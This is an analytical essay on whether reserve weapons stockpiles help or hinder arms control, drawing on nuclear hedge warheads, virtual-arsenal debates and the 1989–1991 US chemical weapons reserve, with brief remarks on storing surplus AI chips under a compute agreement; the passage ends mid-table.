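# Do reserve stockpiles make deeper arms cuts possible or breakout easier?

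## The two arguments about reserves

Arms-limitation agreements cap how many weapons of a given kind a state may keep ready for use. A state that accepts a cap usually owns more than the cap allows, so it must either destroy the surplus or store it. Governments often choose storage. In September 2017 the United States had 3,822 nuclear warheads in its stockpile, while New START, its treaty with Russia, let each country deploy 1,550 on long-range missiles and bombers. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran moved most of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage under international inspection.

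Some disarmament analysts argue that a state with weapons in reserve feels safe enough to accept deeper cuts. Others argue that reserves keep rivals suspicious and give any state that wants to cheat a head start. The dispute gained some urgency when New START expired in February 2026. Jennifer Knox estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that, without limits, the United States and Russia could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

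### What counts as a reserve

A hedge stockpile, or reserve, is a stock of weapons or equipment that a state keeps out of use but does not destroy, as insurance against a failed agreement, a technical fault or a new threat. The term comes from American nuclear planning. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, traces it in *Nuclear "Hedging," Arms Control, and Today's Strategic Challenges* (2023) to a 1994 policy review that called for the United States to lead the way toward disarmament while hedging against surprises. The US Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons* (2020), gives technical and geopolitical reasons for a hedge, since a whole family of warheads might turn out to be faulty or relations with another power might worsen. Before 1991 the United States could respond to such surprises by making new warheads. It then stopped making them and has relied on spares since.

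Some of those spares could be used much sooner than others. The Pentagon sorts its warheads into six readiness states. The readiest are on missiles or available for loading onto bombers. "Active hedge" warheads are complete and working but kept in storage. "Inactive hedge" warheads lack tritium, a radioactive gas that decays over time, so technicians would have to install a fresh supply before the warheads could be used.

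Breakout means leaving or violating a limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. Breakout time runs from the decision to break the limit to the moment the state has the prohibited capability. A reserve can shorten that time through upload, which means putting reserve warheads back on missiles or bombers that carry fewer than they can. Each of the 400 American land-based missiles on duty carries one warhead, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates in *The Aftermath* (2026) that about half of them could carry three. Reconstitution, which means rebuilding a dismantled capability from stored parts, material or know-how, is usually slower. Perkovich and Acton, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describe some versions with lead times of weeks and others with lead times of months.

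Monitored storage is a compromise between destroying equipment and storing it unmonitored. The equipment stays unused under seals, cameras or inspectors, so other states notice if the owner removes any of it, but nothing physically prevents removal.

The same choice could arise for AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that developers train the largest models on thousands of these chips at once. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that such clusters draw a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain, which makes them comparatively easy to monitor. An agreement limiting AI might therefore cap chips or the computing they do, and its members would have surplus chips to destroy or store.

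### Reserves as reassurance

The argument for reserves starts from the fear of being cheated. A state that disarms while its rival secretly keeps its weapons may end up worse off than if it had never signed, and that fear makes states less willing to cut. A reserve reduces the loss because the cheated state can bring stored weapons back into service, so it can accept a lower limit. The fear grows as limits fall, because 50 hidden warheads hardly matter next to 1,500 but could matter a great deal next to 100.

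A reserve may also make cheating less tempting. Fred Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator unless the violator also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. The consequences he examined included military measures by the injured country to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. The injured country could do that quickly by deploying weapons from a reserve.

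Some testimony suggests that the argument describes real decisions. Perkovich and Acton judged that the assumption of a hedge had helped make the United States willing to shrink its arsenal. Ford recalls that US policy had to reassure both Americans who wanted steady movement toward disarmament and those who worried about moving too fast, and that the reserve was meant for the second group. But Ford defended the hedge while in office, and a government that wanted to keep its warheads anyway would also describe them as a condition for cuts.

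### Reserves as a source of mistrust

The argument against reserves is that a rival cannot tell whether working weapons in storage are insurance or preparation for a breakout, since the same weapons would serve for both. So the rival keeps a reserve of its own and plans for an arms race. It also discounts the other side's cuts, because it counts the weapons that side could field within a few months as well as those already fielded.

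Closer inspection would help, but states resist it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this resistance to a dilemma in which the access needed to show compliance can also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Inspectors who count every item in a depot still learn little about what the owner plans to do with them. According to Baker, when verification is weak, states have less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat before the other side does. His reasoning assumes either that each state does better by defecting whatever the other does, or that each would cooperate if it could trust the other but does not trust it.

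The negotiators of New START tried to guard against this danger. They limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and capped deployed and non-deployed launchers together at 800 so that neither could quickly expand from a stock of spares. They did not limit warheads in storage. With the treaty gone, the Federation of American Scientists expects both governments to fall back on worst-case planning, in part because each knows how many warheads the other could upload. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also reports growing opposition to further reductions in Europe and the United States, but it attributes this mainly to Russia's modernization programmes and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, so reserves explain at most part of the opposition.

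Ford, who thinks the hedge was sound policy, grants that a full upload race between the United States and Russia would probably leave both with far more deployed warheads and neither with an advantage. He adds that China's build-up complicates the calculation. Even if both governments expect a race to be futile, starting late could still be dangerous for either of them.

Both arguments can be right, since every state with a reserve is also another state's rival. Which effect is larger depends on how a state cheats, as simple arithmetic shows.

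### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two states each have 100 weapons in service, which is the limit. Either can build 10 new ones a month. A state with a reserve has another 120 in storage and can load 30 of them a month.

In a hidden build-up, a state secretly makes or acquires more weapons than the limit allows. Suppose one side adds 10 weapons a month for 12 months, going from 100 to 220, and stops when the other side finds out. A victim that can only build 10 a month needs 12 months to match it, while one that loads 30 a month from a reserve needs 4. If the violator keeps building 10 a month after it is found out, the victim without a reserve never catches up, but a victim that loads and builds at the same time adds 40 a month and still draws level in 4 months. A reserve helps the victim less if the violator has one too and starts loading it at the same pace.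 The gap then stays at 120, although the ratio between the two forces falls from 2.2 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1.

In an open dash, a state brings its reserves back into use as fast as possible without hiding it. Suppose the other side takes two months to react. If both have reserves, the first mover leads by 60 when the other begins to load, because it has been loading 30 a month for two months. If neither has a reserve, the first mover can only build, and it leads by 20. The lead of 60 is temporary because the second mover finishes loading two months after the first, so a government that meant to attack or make demands would act before then.

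So reserves help against hidden cheating but make a dash worse. The table adds the cases in which only one state has a reserve. It assumes that a violator caught in a hidden build-up stops at 220 and leaves any reserve in storage. In a dash, a state with a reserve loads it, and a state without one builds new weapons.

| Who has a reserve | Months to match a hidden build-up | Largest lead in an open dash |
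|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 12 | 20 |
| Both states | 4 | 60 |
| Only the state that cheats or moves first | 12 | 100 |
| Only the other state | 4 | 20 |

Unequal reserves are bad for the state with the smaller one. If only the first mover has a reserve, it loads for four months and reaches 220. Its rival spends the first two of those months reacting and the next two building, and reaches 120. The rival then needs another ten months to catch up, provided the first mover builds nothing more. A state that foresees this has good reason to refuse a lower limit until the other side destroys its surplus, or to acquire a surplus itself.

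In practice, reserves are seldom equal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could in theory add 800 to 900 warheads to its submarines and Russia 200 to 300, although they could add similar numbers to their land-based missiles. The inequality is greatest for states with no nuclear weapons, and Perkovich and Acton expected many of them to consider a reserve held by former nuclear powers unfair.

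Faster loading would let the victim of a hidden build-up catch up sooner, but it would also increase the lead a state could gain in a dash. If each state could load 60 a month, the victim would catch up in 2 months, and the lead in a dash would rise to 120. States might also compete to load faster. *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, from the New Paradigms Forum, lists an arms race in the speed of reconstitution as one danger.

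Shortening the lag has no such drawback. If inspectors at a monitored store cut the lag from two months to half a month, a first mover with a reserve would lead by only 15 weapons, less than the 20 it could gain by building new ones over an unnoticed two months. That is the best case for monitored storage. But part of the lag is political, because governments need time to believe the report and agree on a response, and seals can't shorten that part. Daley has the same worry about AI agreements: if monitors catch a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the warning comes too late.

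The level of the limit also matters. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (2005) imagined two sides that feel reasonably secure as long as neither outnumbers the other by 2 to 1. By that standard the dash in the example is tolerable, since it leaves the first mover with 160 against 100. If the limit were 50 and the reserves stayed the same, the dash would give 110 against 50, which is more than 2 to 1. Without reserves it would give 70 against 50. A reserve that persuades a state to accept a lower limit can therefore make that limit more dangerous, which fits Schelling's wider worry that arms races might be more violent when they start from a low level.

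### What the evidence would look like

Five cases since 1991 allow a partial test of the two arguments: an American chemical weapons reserve, tanks and artillery stored under a European treaty, American and Russian reserve warheads, North Korea's sealed fuel rods, and Iran's stored centrifuges. In each case, it helps to ask whether the reserve was needed to reach agreement, and whether and how quickly the owner used it.

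If the reassurance argument is right, a state will refuse a limit that requires it to destroy its surplus but accept the same limit if it may store the surplus. Negotiating records can show this directly when a government changes its position over that one point. A state that gives up its reserve and keeps to the limit anyway counts against the argument, as does a reserve that exists mostly for convenience. Dismantling takes time and money, and retired American warheads are stored until a plant in Texas can dismantle them, so a full depot does not prove that anyone demanded a reserve.

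The use of a reserve is harder to interpret because the order of events matters. Deploying it to break a limit supports the mistrust argument, but a state that deploys it after its rival has cheated is using the insurance as intended. If a treaty collapses and the reserve stays in storage, the fear of breakout was probably exaggerated, unless each side held back only because the other could do the same.

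How quickly a state could deploy its reserves should be compared with how long it would need to build the same capability from nothing and how long its rivals would need to react. That speed can vary within one arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, that adding warheads across its submarine fleet would take many months, and that refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. Bomber weapons could therefore contribute to a rapid, open breakout. Refilling the silos would take too long for that, though it might add to U.S. capability in a long competition.

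The five cases also probably make reserves look more compatible with arms control than they are. Each began with a limit that somebody accepted, so they leave out any dispute over reserves that kept governments from agreeing at all.

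## The debate over disarming while keeping the means to rearm

The reserves described so far back up weapons that stay in service. Some disarmament writers have proposed that states destroy or dismantle every nuclear weapon and keep only the means to rebuild them. Nobody has tried this, so the debate rests mostly on reasoning, but it is the extreme case for both arguments about reserves. If reserves reassure states, they might make even total disarmament acceptable, but any race to rearm that they invite should be most dangerous when nobody has a weapon to begin with.

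### Factories in place of missiles

Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea of disarming while keeping the means to rearm to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear plants under an international authority. The planners knew that any government could seize the plants on its own soil and that the authority would have no army able to stop it. They therefore proposed spreading the plants among the leading countries, so that if one government seized its share, the others could seize theirs. From 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued that, in general, a country able to mobilise quickly could accept arms limits more safely.

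Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, built a full proposal on this reasoning in *The Abolition* (1984). Enforcement had been the obstacle for earlier plans, since only a world government seemed able to stop a state from rearming, and almost nobody wanted one. Schell argued that because people could not forget how to make nuclear weapons, a state that broke the ban would soon face rivals that had rebuilt too. A government that foresaw this would have no reason to break the ban. In Schell's words, which Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

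Schell wanted states to prepare their response in advance. They would keep plants, trained workers and fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb) at an agreed level of readiness, and inspectors would check that nobody had started production. They would also keep missile defences, so that a violator with a small, untested force would face large defences tested in the open. His scheme required that no state be able to destroy another's capacity to rearm. The benefit would be a world without warheads that someone could launch by accident or miscalculation.

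Others proposed less drastic versions. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", wanted states to take their weapons apart and keep the pieces. In a 1993 study, Marc Dean Millot and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed leaving the major powers a few weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their own territory. Perkovich and Acton added a slower option, which they called a surge capability.

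| Proposal | Nuclear weapons in service | What states keep in reserve | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schell | None | Plants, workers and fissile material | Weeks |
| Mazarr | None | Warheads, missiles, guidance sets and fissile material, stored apart | Days or weeks for a few dozen weapons |
| RAND | A small number | Capacity to produce warheads | Months for many hundreds, perhaps 2,000 |
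| Surge capability | None | The minimum needed for a slower return | Months |

### Schelling's objection

Thomas Schelling examined a disarmed world as early as 1962 and returned to the subject after Henry Kissinger, George Shultz and other former American officials called for abolishing nuclear weapons in 2007. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) began by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. He thought the useful answer was a timetable showing how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, while India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less. A treaty could lengthen these timetables but not remove them.

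Governments would also suspect one another of secretly keeping fissile material. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He expected any responsible government to make sure it had fissile material available for a crisis, and to assume that others had done the same. When a major war broke out or looked likely, each government would expect its rivals to start building nuclear weapons and would start too, secretly or in the open.

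The first state to finish rearming would have options no other state had. It could bomb its rival's plants while its own kept producing, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the rival let in inspectors or saboteurs to find and wreck anything useful for a bomb. It could strike at the rival's leaders. Any of these could seem like self-defence, because a government that held back would risk the same treatment once its rival had rearmed.

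Governments would expect a race to rearm and prepare for it in peacetime. Each would keep plans to rebuild quickly, drill its staff and mark its rivals' plants as targets, so any crisis, whatever its cause, could set off the race. Schelling added in 1962 that a state might even start a war with its existing conventional forces, because waiting would let its enemy strike or mobilise first (quoted in Fuhrmann, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, 2024).

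Schell and Schelling agreed that threatened states would rebuild their weapons. They disagreed about what would happen after the first state finished but before the second did. Schell's system works only if the slower state's plants survive that period, while Schelling expected those plants to be among the first targets.

Schelling's historical evidence is the Second World War, which began without nuclear weapons and ended with their use. The war shows how quickly governments can produce such weapons under pressure, but only one country built them, so it is a weak guide to a race between prepared rivals. Ford also cites 1914, when German planners believed they had to win victories before Russia finished mobilising its army.

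Mazarr, who defended virtual arsenals, replied that governments were highly unlikely to adopt plans to fire weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford sees little basis for that confidence, because the winner of a race to rearm would keep its advantage only until the loser caught up. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems who also defended virtual arsenals, argued that the first weapons back in service would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford answers that if weapons in service are so stabilizing, it is hard to see why states should dismantle them at all.

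Schelling himself suggested a solution that he said "might, just might" work. The rivals could agree to rearm together, each building a small force under the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. Each side could then see that the other was not racing ahead, and both would end up able to retaliate. But governments would have to strike this bargain during the crisis that made them want weapons, though they could negotiate the pace and the inspection rules while relations were still good.

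### Warheads in escrow

Schelling had a separate objection to "strategic escrow", in which states would remove warheads from missiles and bombers and store them some distance away under international supervision. During the Cold War the United States had learned to protect its forces by spreading them out, for example by placing Minuteman missile silos far enough apart that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Escrow would instead gather the warheads into a few stores, and inspection would make it impossible to keep the locations secret.

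Storing warheads apart from their missiles would also give an attacker more ways to disable each weapon. The attacker could destroy the missile, the warhead or the means of moving the warhead to the missile. If only a few routes connected the stores with the bases, sabotage might be enough.

In the previous section's worked example, where both states have reserves, an open dash gives the first mover a lead of 60 weapons. If the first mover also destroys its rival's store before the rival begins to load, the rival can only build new weapons, and the lead reaches 100. Monitored storage therefore has a drawback that the example left out, because the inspectors who give earlier warning of a dash also confirm where the store is.

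Schelling also pointed out that steps to make forces ready in a crisis should be hard to notice, so that they do not alarm the other side, but also easy to notice, so that the other side can tell when nobody is taking them. He thought the best compromise was to need as few such steps as possible, which is a reason to be wary of any arrangement that separates weapons into parts.

### Ford's list of problems

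Ford reached many of the same conclusions, although he favoured reserves. In 2007, as an American official, he suggested that deterring breakout from a world without nuclear weapons might have to rely partly on the capacity to rebuild them. In 2010 he described the risks of this approach.

Ford expected states to compete over how fast they could rebuild. They might choose warhead designs that are easy to assemble, or make components in advance and store them. Some states would also start with an advantage. Ford cites James Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin, who noted that Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its warheads once and maintains them. Russia can therefore probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States can. Ford could not see how a treaty would even out such differences, which also include secret designs, military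 routines and how quickly a government can decide.

Rebuilding would also take many steps, and an enemy could disrupt any of them. To eliminate a missile on a patrolling submarine, an enemy must destroy the missile or the submarine, both of which are difficult. If the warhead is in pieces, the missile in storage and the submarine in port, the enemy could instead attack assembly plants, depots, piers or roads. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed putting rebuilding facilities deep underground. Ford replied that separate bunkers would not be enough, because the links between them and the means of using the finished weapons would have to survive too.

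Many states might start building nuclear weapons at the same time. Brad Roberts, a contributor to Mazarr's book, estimated that perhaps 40 countries were technically able to do so. If the major powers made readiness to rebuild their official policy, others would have reason to copy them, and Roberts warned of "wildfire" proliferation. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND authors, wondered whether an American president would dare to restart production if doing so could set off programmes around the world. A rival that expected the president to hesitate would be less deterred by the reserve.

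The capacity to rebuild may also fail to deter a state that wants nuclear weapons for reasons other than gaining an advantage over nuclear rivals. A country afraid of a neighbour's stronger army might welcome a return to a nuclear-armed world, since it would be safer there than in a disarmed one. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz worried that an aggressor could seize territory before its victim had rebuilt its arsenal, and that the victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to get it back.

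Ford's best evidence concerns lost skills. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium cores for American warheads, closed in 1989. The Los Alamos laboratory delivered its first replacement core in 2003, but none passed the government's quality review until 2007. Engineers preparing to renew an older warhead, the W-76, found that nobody could still make one of its materials, Fogbank. Most of the people who had made it were gone and had left few records. The engineers had planned to begin the renewal in 2007 but did not have certified Fogbank until 2008. Both efforts succeeded, but a country relying on factories and know-how could evidently need years to rebuild its more sophisticated weapons, though crude ones would be easier.

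Ford still thought that keeping a capacity to rebuild might be the "least worst" choice for states that had given up their arsenals. The technology was spreading, so many countries would have some such capacity whatever the former nuclear powers did. He also thought the idea could help with further cuts even if it failed in a world without nuclear weapons, and the United States was already planning to replace some reserve warheads with production capacity.

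### Weeks or months

Perkovich and Acton also considered some capacity to rebuild inevitable. Former nuclear powers would still have their weapons scientists and engineers, even if they demolished every plant. Democracies would probably want to keep more than this expertise, since an opposition party could easily accuse the government of leaving the country defenceless. South Africa, the only state to have eliminated an arsenal it built itself, did so in secret.

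One question in the debate is how quickly a state should be able to rebuild its weapons. A virtual arsenal that a state could rebuild in weeks might deter breakout and persuade allies of the former nuclear powers not to build weapons of their own. Perkovich and Acton doubted that a surge capability, with its lead time of months, would reassure those allies as much as a virtual arsenal would. But a faster capability is easier to misuse. A government might begin to rebuild during a crisis to show its resolve, and its rival might race to keep up. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, concluded that a world in which a few states kept modest arsenals would be more stable in the long run than one with only virtual arsenals.

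A longer lead time gives more warning but does not shorten the first mover's monopoly. Suppose again that both states have given up all their weapons and that the rival takes two months to react. If each needs half a month to produce a first weapon, the first mover has one a month and a half before its rival starts. If each needs six months, the rival starts four months before any weapon exists, and other governments have that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack the plants. In both cases the first mover has the only nuclear weapons for two months. A faster reaction would shorten that period, and a difference in building speed could lengthen or erase it.

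Rebuilding might also become slower over time. Perkovich and Acton cited research suggesting that workers can learn some weapon-making skills only from other workers. If states stopped training successors, former nuclear powers would eventually find weapons as hard to build as any other state would. That would weaken Schelling's objection, but it would also remove the deterrent Schell relied on. Perkovich and Acton did not choose between these outcomes. They thought virtual arsenals might be acceptable as a temporary stage, and urged governments to study which rebuilding capabilities they could tolerate in one another.

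In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) considered virtual abolition, in which states disarm but keep the means to rearm. He judged its stability by whether states would have much incentive to rearm simply because they feared that an adversary might. He noted that virtual abolition appeals to the same self-help reasoning that people usually cite against disarmament, since each state would still rely on its own power to respond.

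The arguments above suggest several conditions for passing that test. Rebuilding capacity would have to survive an attack, and rivals would have to rebuild at similar speeds. Governments would need to detect a violation well before the first weapon was ready. A violator's first few weapons would also have to be too few, or too easy to intercept, to decide a conflict. Some of these conditions work against each other, because inspections that give early warning also reveal where the plants are, making them easier to attack. Mazarr conceded that it was unclear whether anyone could reconcile verification with survival.

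### What states that could build the bomb have gained

Nobody can observe a world that has given up nuclear weapons, but there is evidence about states, such as Japan, that could have built them and did not. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls these states latent nuclear powers. For *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he worked with nuclear engineers to list every plant that enriched uranium or separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two ways of making fissile material. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 of these countries made only laboratory quantities, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten went on to build weapons.

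Fuhrmann identifies three ways a latent power might deter others. It can threaten to build nuclear weapons if a rival attacks it. It can threaten to build and use a nuclear weapon during a war, which is close to Schell's idea. Or it can leave rivals unsure whether it already has one. But the punishment comes late and is costly to carry out, and making any of these threats may provoke an attack. He therefore expects latent deterrence to work only when the state can already make fissile material and has something vital at stake. Restraint, meaning visibly not racing for a bomb, reduces the danger of provoking others.

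To test this, he examined pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. One outcome was how similarly the rivals voted at the United Nations, a standard measure of whether governments want the same things. He compared the change after one rival gained the ability to make fissile material with the change in similar pairs that had not. When the new latent power showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12% closer, and the effect lasted at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32% further apart.

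The other results fit this pattern. Restrained latent powers had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained powers allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. States that raced for a bomb faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps had earlier counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

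A state gives up little by changing its vote at the United Nations, so closer voting is weak evidence of deterrence. The fall in crises is more relevant, but a state may show restraint because relations with its rival are already improving, and statistical matching can only partly correct for that. Fuhrmann acknowledges that he could have missed secret plants. He also acknowledges that his figures record what latent powers did, while deterrence depends on what their rivals believed, and officials in the same government often disagree about that. He therefore gives more weight to case studies than to the statistics. In declassified Brazilian documents, for example, officials wrote that the ability to build a bomb gave the country bargaining power.

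Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more sceptical, having found in 2017 that latency by itself brought few security benefits. Fuhrmann attributes this to earlier studies not separating the cases where latency works from those where it fails. He accepts that latency offers little protection against a fast invasion unless the defender is within days of a bomb, and he doubts that any non-nuclear state is that close. In August 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to produce a weapon by April 1991, but the war over Kuwait ended in February.

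Fuhrmann sees some reason to believe that former nuclear powers could still deter one another after disarming. His evidence supports this only weakly, because all the states he studied existed in a world where others had nuclear weapons, and several had American protection. He also distinguishes restraint from racing, but in the crisis Schelling described, every state would be preparing to rebuild, so none could easily show restraint.

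### Which objections apply above zero

Schelling's strongest objection, that the first state to finish rearming could dictate terms, applies mainly when states have no nuclear weapons. If states keep weapons that can survive an attack, the first to redeploy its reserve still cannot disarm its rival. Waltz made the same point when he wrote that forces able to strike back had eliminated the temptation to move first, and that virtual arsenals would revive that temptation.

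However, the danger grows gradually as arsenals shrink because, as Kahn argued, larger forces can absorb a violation more easily. If each side were limited to 20 weapons, the 20-weapon lead that a state could gain even without a reserve would give it the 2 to 1 advantage that Schelling thought dangerous. Safety also depends on where the weapons are kept. A state with 20 warheads on submarines at sea may be safer than one with 100 at a few known bases.

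The fears of land grabs and of many states rearming at once are also weaker if states keep some weapons in service. A state with such weapons can threaten immediate retaliation and protect allies that might otherwise build their own. A race between two powers to return their reserves to service could still push a third to expand its arsenal, as China's case suggests. The loss of skills matters only where the reserve consists of production capacity, because a state with complete warheads in storage has to maintain them but does not need to know how to make them.

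Schelling's warning about central storage applies at any level of arms. But if the owner still has deployed weapons, an attack on a store would destroy only its reserve, so the attacker would risk retaliation for a limited gain. The risk of attack is greater for reserves of equipment that cannot be used to retaliate, which could include concentrated stores of AI chips.

States that kept some weapons would compete over the speed of rebuilding as much as disarmed states would, as the earlier example showed. Unequal speeds would also still be a problem, because they would give the slower state a reason to refuse deeper cuts. Schelling's idea of an agreed and inspected return to higher numbers may be more useful here than in the disarmed world for which he proposed it. Governments that still had weapons in service could wait for inspectors more safely, because starting a month late would harm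 them less.

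## The chemical weapons reserve that the United States gave up in 1991

Most governments agreed to abolish chemical weapons without keeping reserves, whereas nobody has tried abolishing nuclear weapons while keeping the means to rebuild them. The United States first insisted on keeping a small chemical stock and then dropped that demand, so the negotiating record includes other governments' reactions to both positions.

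The talks took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which had 39 member states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of poison gas in war, but it let states keep stockpiles, and the United States and others reserved the right to use gas in retaliation. The negotiators wanted a new treaty to ban the weapons themselves.

### The 2 per cent proposal

In a speech to the United Nations in September 1989, President Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stockpile in the first eight years of a treaty if the Soviet Union joined (Bush, 1989). The United States would destroy the last 2 per cent within ten years, but only once every state capable of making chemical weapons had signed. He said more than 20 states had such weapons or could make them.

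The administration wanted to be able to retaliate in kind if a state outside the treaty attacked with gas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990), the American stockpile was believed to be 25,000 to 30,000 tons, so the remaining 2 per cent would have been 500 to 600 tons. That would have been less than the 1,000 tons that a French study cited in the article gave as the smallest militarily significant stockpile.

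The United States gave up less than it seemed to when it offered to destroy the other 98 per cent. As Tucker points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Congress had in 1985 ordered the destruction of the older weapons, whatever other states did. The Pentagon had meanwhile begun making binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals combine to form the poison. Johan Molander, the deputy head of Sweden's delegation, recalled in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* (1990) that Washington at first wanted to keep making these under the treaty, up to the 2 per cent level. He wrote that pressure from Congress, industry and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ended the binary programme. The administration then proposed to fill the reserve from existing weapons.

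In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that included the reserve. Under the *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990), published by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, each country would stop production and cut its stocks to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. Once a worldwide treaty took effect, each would have eight years to get down to 500 tonnes. The treaty's members would then hold a special conference to decide whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the rest.

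The two governments also agreed that the conference could decide to go ahead only by a majority that included every participating state that had publicly declared a stockpile before the end of 1991 and joined the treaty promptly. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had made such a declaration, so each would have had a veto.

This agreement gives the reassurance argument some support. Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington had agreed to stop production in exchange for Soviet acceptance of the 2 per cent reserve. The Soviets had wanted to destroy everything within ten years. But the reserve could have done little against Soviet cheating. The Pentagon estimated the Soviet stockpile at 75,000 tons, while Soviet officials reportedly said about 40,000. If the Pentagon was right, the Soviet Union could have hidden up to 35,000 tons, which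 a 500-tonne reserve would not have offset. The reserve made more sense as insurance against smaller states outside the treaty.

### Objections in Geneva

According to Molander, the proposal caused "an indignant outcry" among non-aligned states and "sullen, silent despair among most allies". Most of these governments had no chemical weapons and would have had to renounce them for good, while the two largest owners decided whether to finish disarming.

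Molander thought the proposal would discourage states from joining, which would defeat its purpose. It also implied that chemical weapons were important for national security. If the two strongest military powers needed them, weaker states could claim to need them more, so he feared that the reserve would encourage the weapons to spread. The terms of the veto made this worse, because a state could qualify for a veto by declaring a stockpile before the deadline.

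The dispute also affected the talks on inspection. Molander blamed the sour mood partly on the reserve and partly on the lack of clear instructions to American negotiators. In that mood, China questioned challenge inspections, which would let one member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory. Many non-aligned states refused even to discuss an extra kind of inspection for chemical plants. Some of them had other grievances, such as Western resistance to promising help to victims of a chemical attack, so the reserve was not the only cause. Still, their refusal broadly fits the mistrust argument, since states had less reason to open their factories under a treaty that the major powers might never fully carry out.

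Molander suggested a compromise in which members would review the treaty after five years, with no state holding a veto. It would also let members retaliate in kind against states outside the treaty, but not against one another, until the last stocks were gone.

### Bush drops the reserve

On 13 May 1991, ten weeks after the Gulf War, President Bush gave up both the reserve and the right to retaliate in kind (Bush 1991, *Statement on Chemical Weapons*). Once the treaty took effect, the United States would never use chemical weapons against any state, and it committed unconditionally to destroying its whole stockpile within ten years. To encourage states to join, Bush proposed that members refuse to sell materials related to chemical weapons to those that stayed out. He also offered to help other states destroy their stockpiles and asked the negotiators to set a deadline for finishing the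 treaty.

The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that the administration now admitted the reserve had been extremely unpopular in Geneva, where only the Soviets had endorsed it. It added that the United States was partly removing obstacles it had created itself.

The Gulf War probably made the reversal easier. Before the fighting, Molander thought Iraq's threats to use gas had strengthened the case for keeping the means to retaliate. But Iraq did not use gas, and the American-led coalition won with conventional weapons, so many observers concluded that the United States could answer a chemical attack without chemical weapons. The decision not to retaliate with gas may have come earlier. *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991), a record of a meeting at Rougemont in early May, quotes the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson as saying that senior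 American officials had deliberately not reaffirmed retaliation in kind during the crisis. He thought they had probably decided against using gas even if Iraq did.

Officials were optimistic about the treaty before Bush spoke. In March 1991 Ronald Lehman, who ran the American arms control agency, expected it to be ready for signature in 1992. At Rougemont the Australian ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, expected it by spring of that year. He named problems with controls on civil industry, challenge inspections, and the structure, financing and powers of the organisation that would run the treaty. He did not mention the reserve, but he was counting on a package deal that covered security questions and may have assumed that Washington would give way.

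The concession left other disputes open. *Arms Control*, published by the US General Accounting Office in September 1991, listed two: how challenge inspections should work, and how to bring every state capable of making the weapons into the treaty. New Zealand's disarmament minister, quoted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1991), hoped that Bush's move would provide "some of the necessary impetus". The United States later softened its demands on inspection too. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that opposed the treaty, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the two concessions sped up the talks.

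Negotiators kept working between the regular sessions that winter and completed the text on 7 August 1992, according to the White House statement by Fitzwater (1992). That was a few months later than O'Sullivan had predicted, so the concession did not produce a treaty sooner than he already expected. But the talks could have stalled without the concession, because allies and non-aligned states both disliked the reserve, which gave governments wary of inspections a good excuse to resist them.

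### What replaced the reserve

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their weapons under inspection, but its schedule let them keep most of their stock at first. They had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. They also had to destroy or convert the plants that had made the weapons.

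| | Stock a state could keep after ten years | Retaliation in kind |
|---|---|---|
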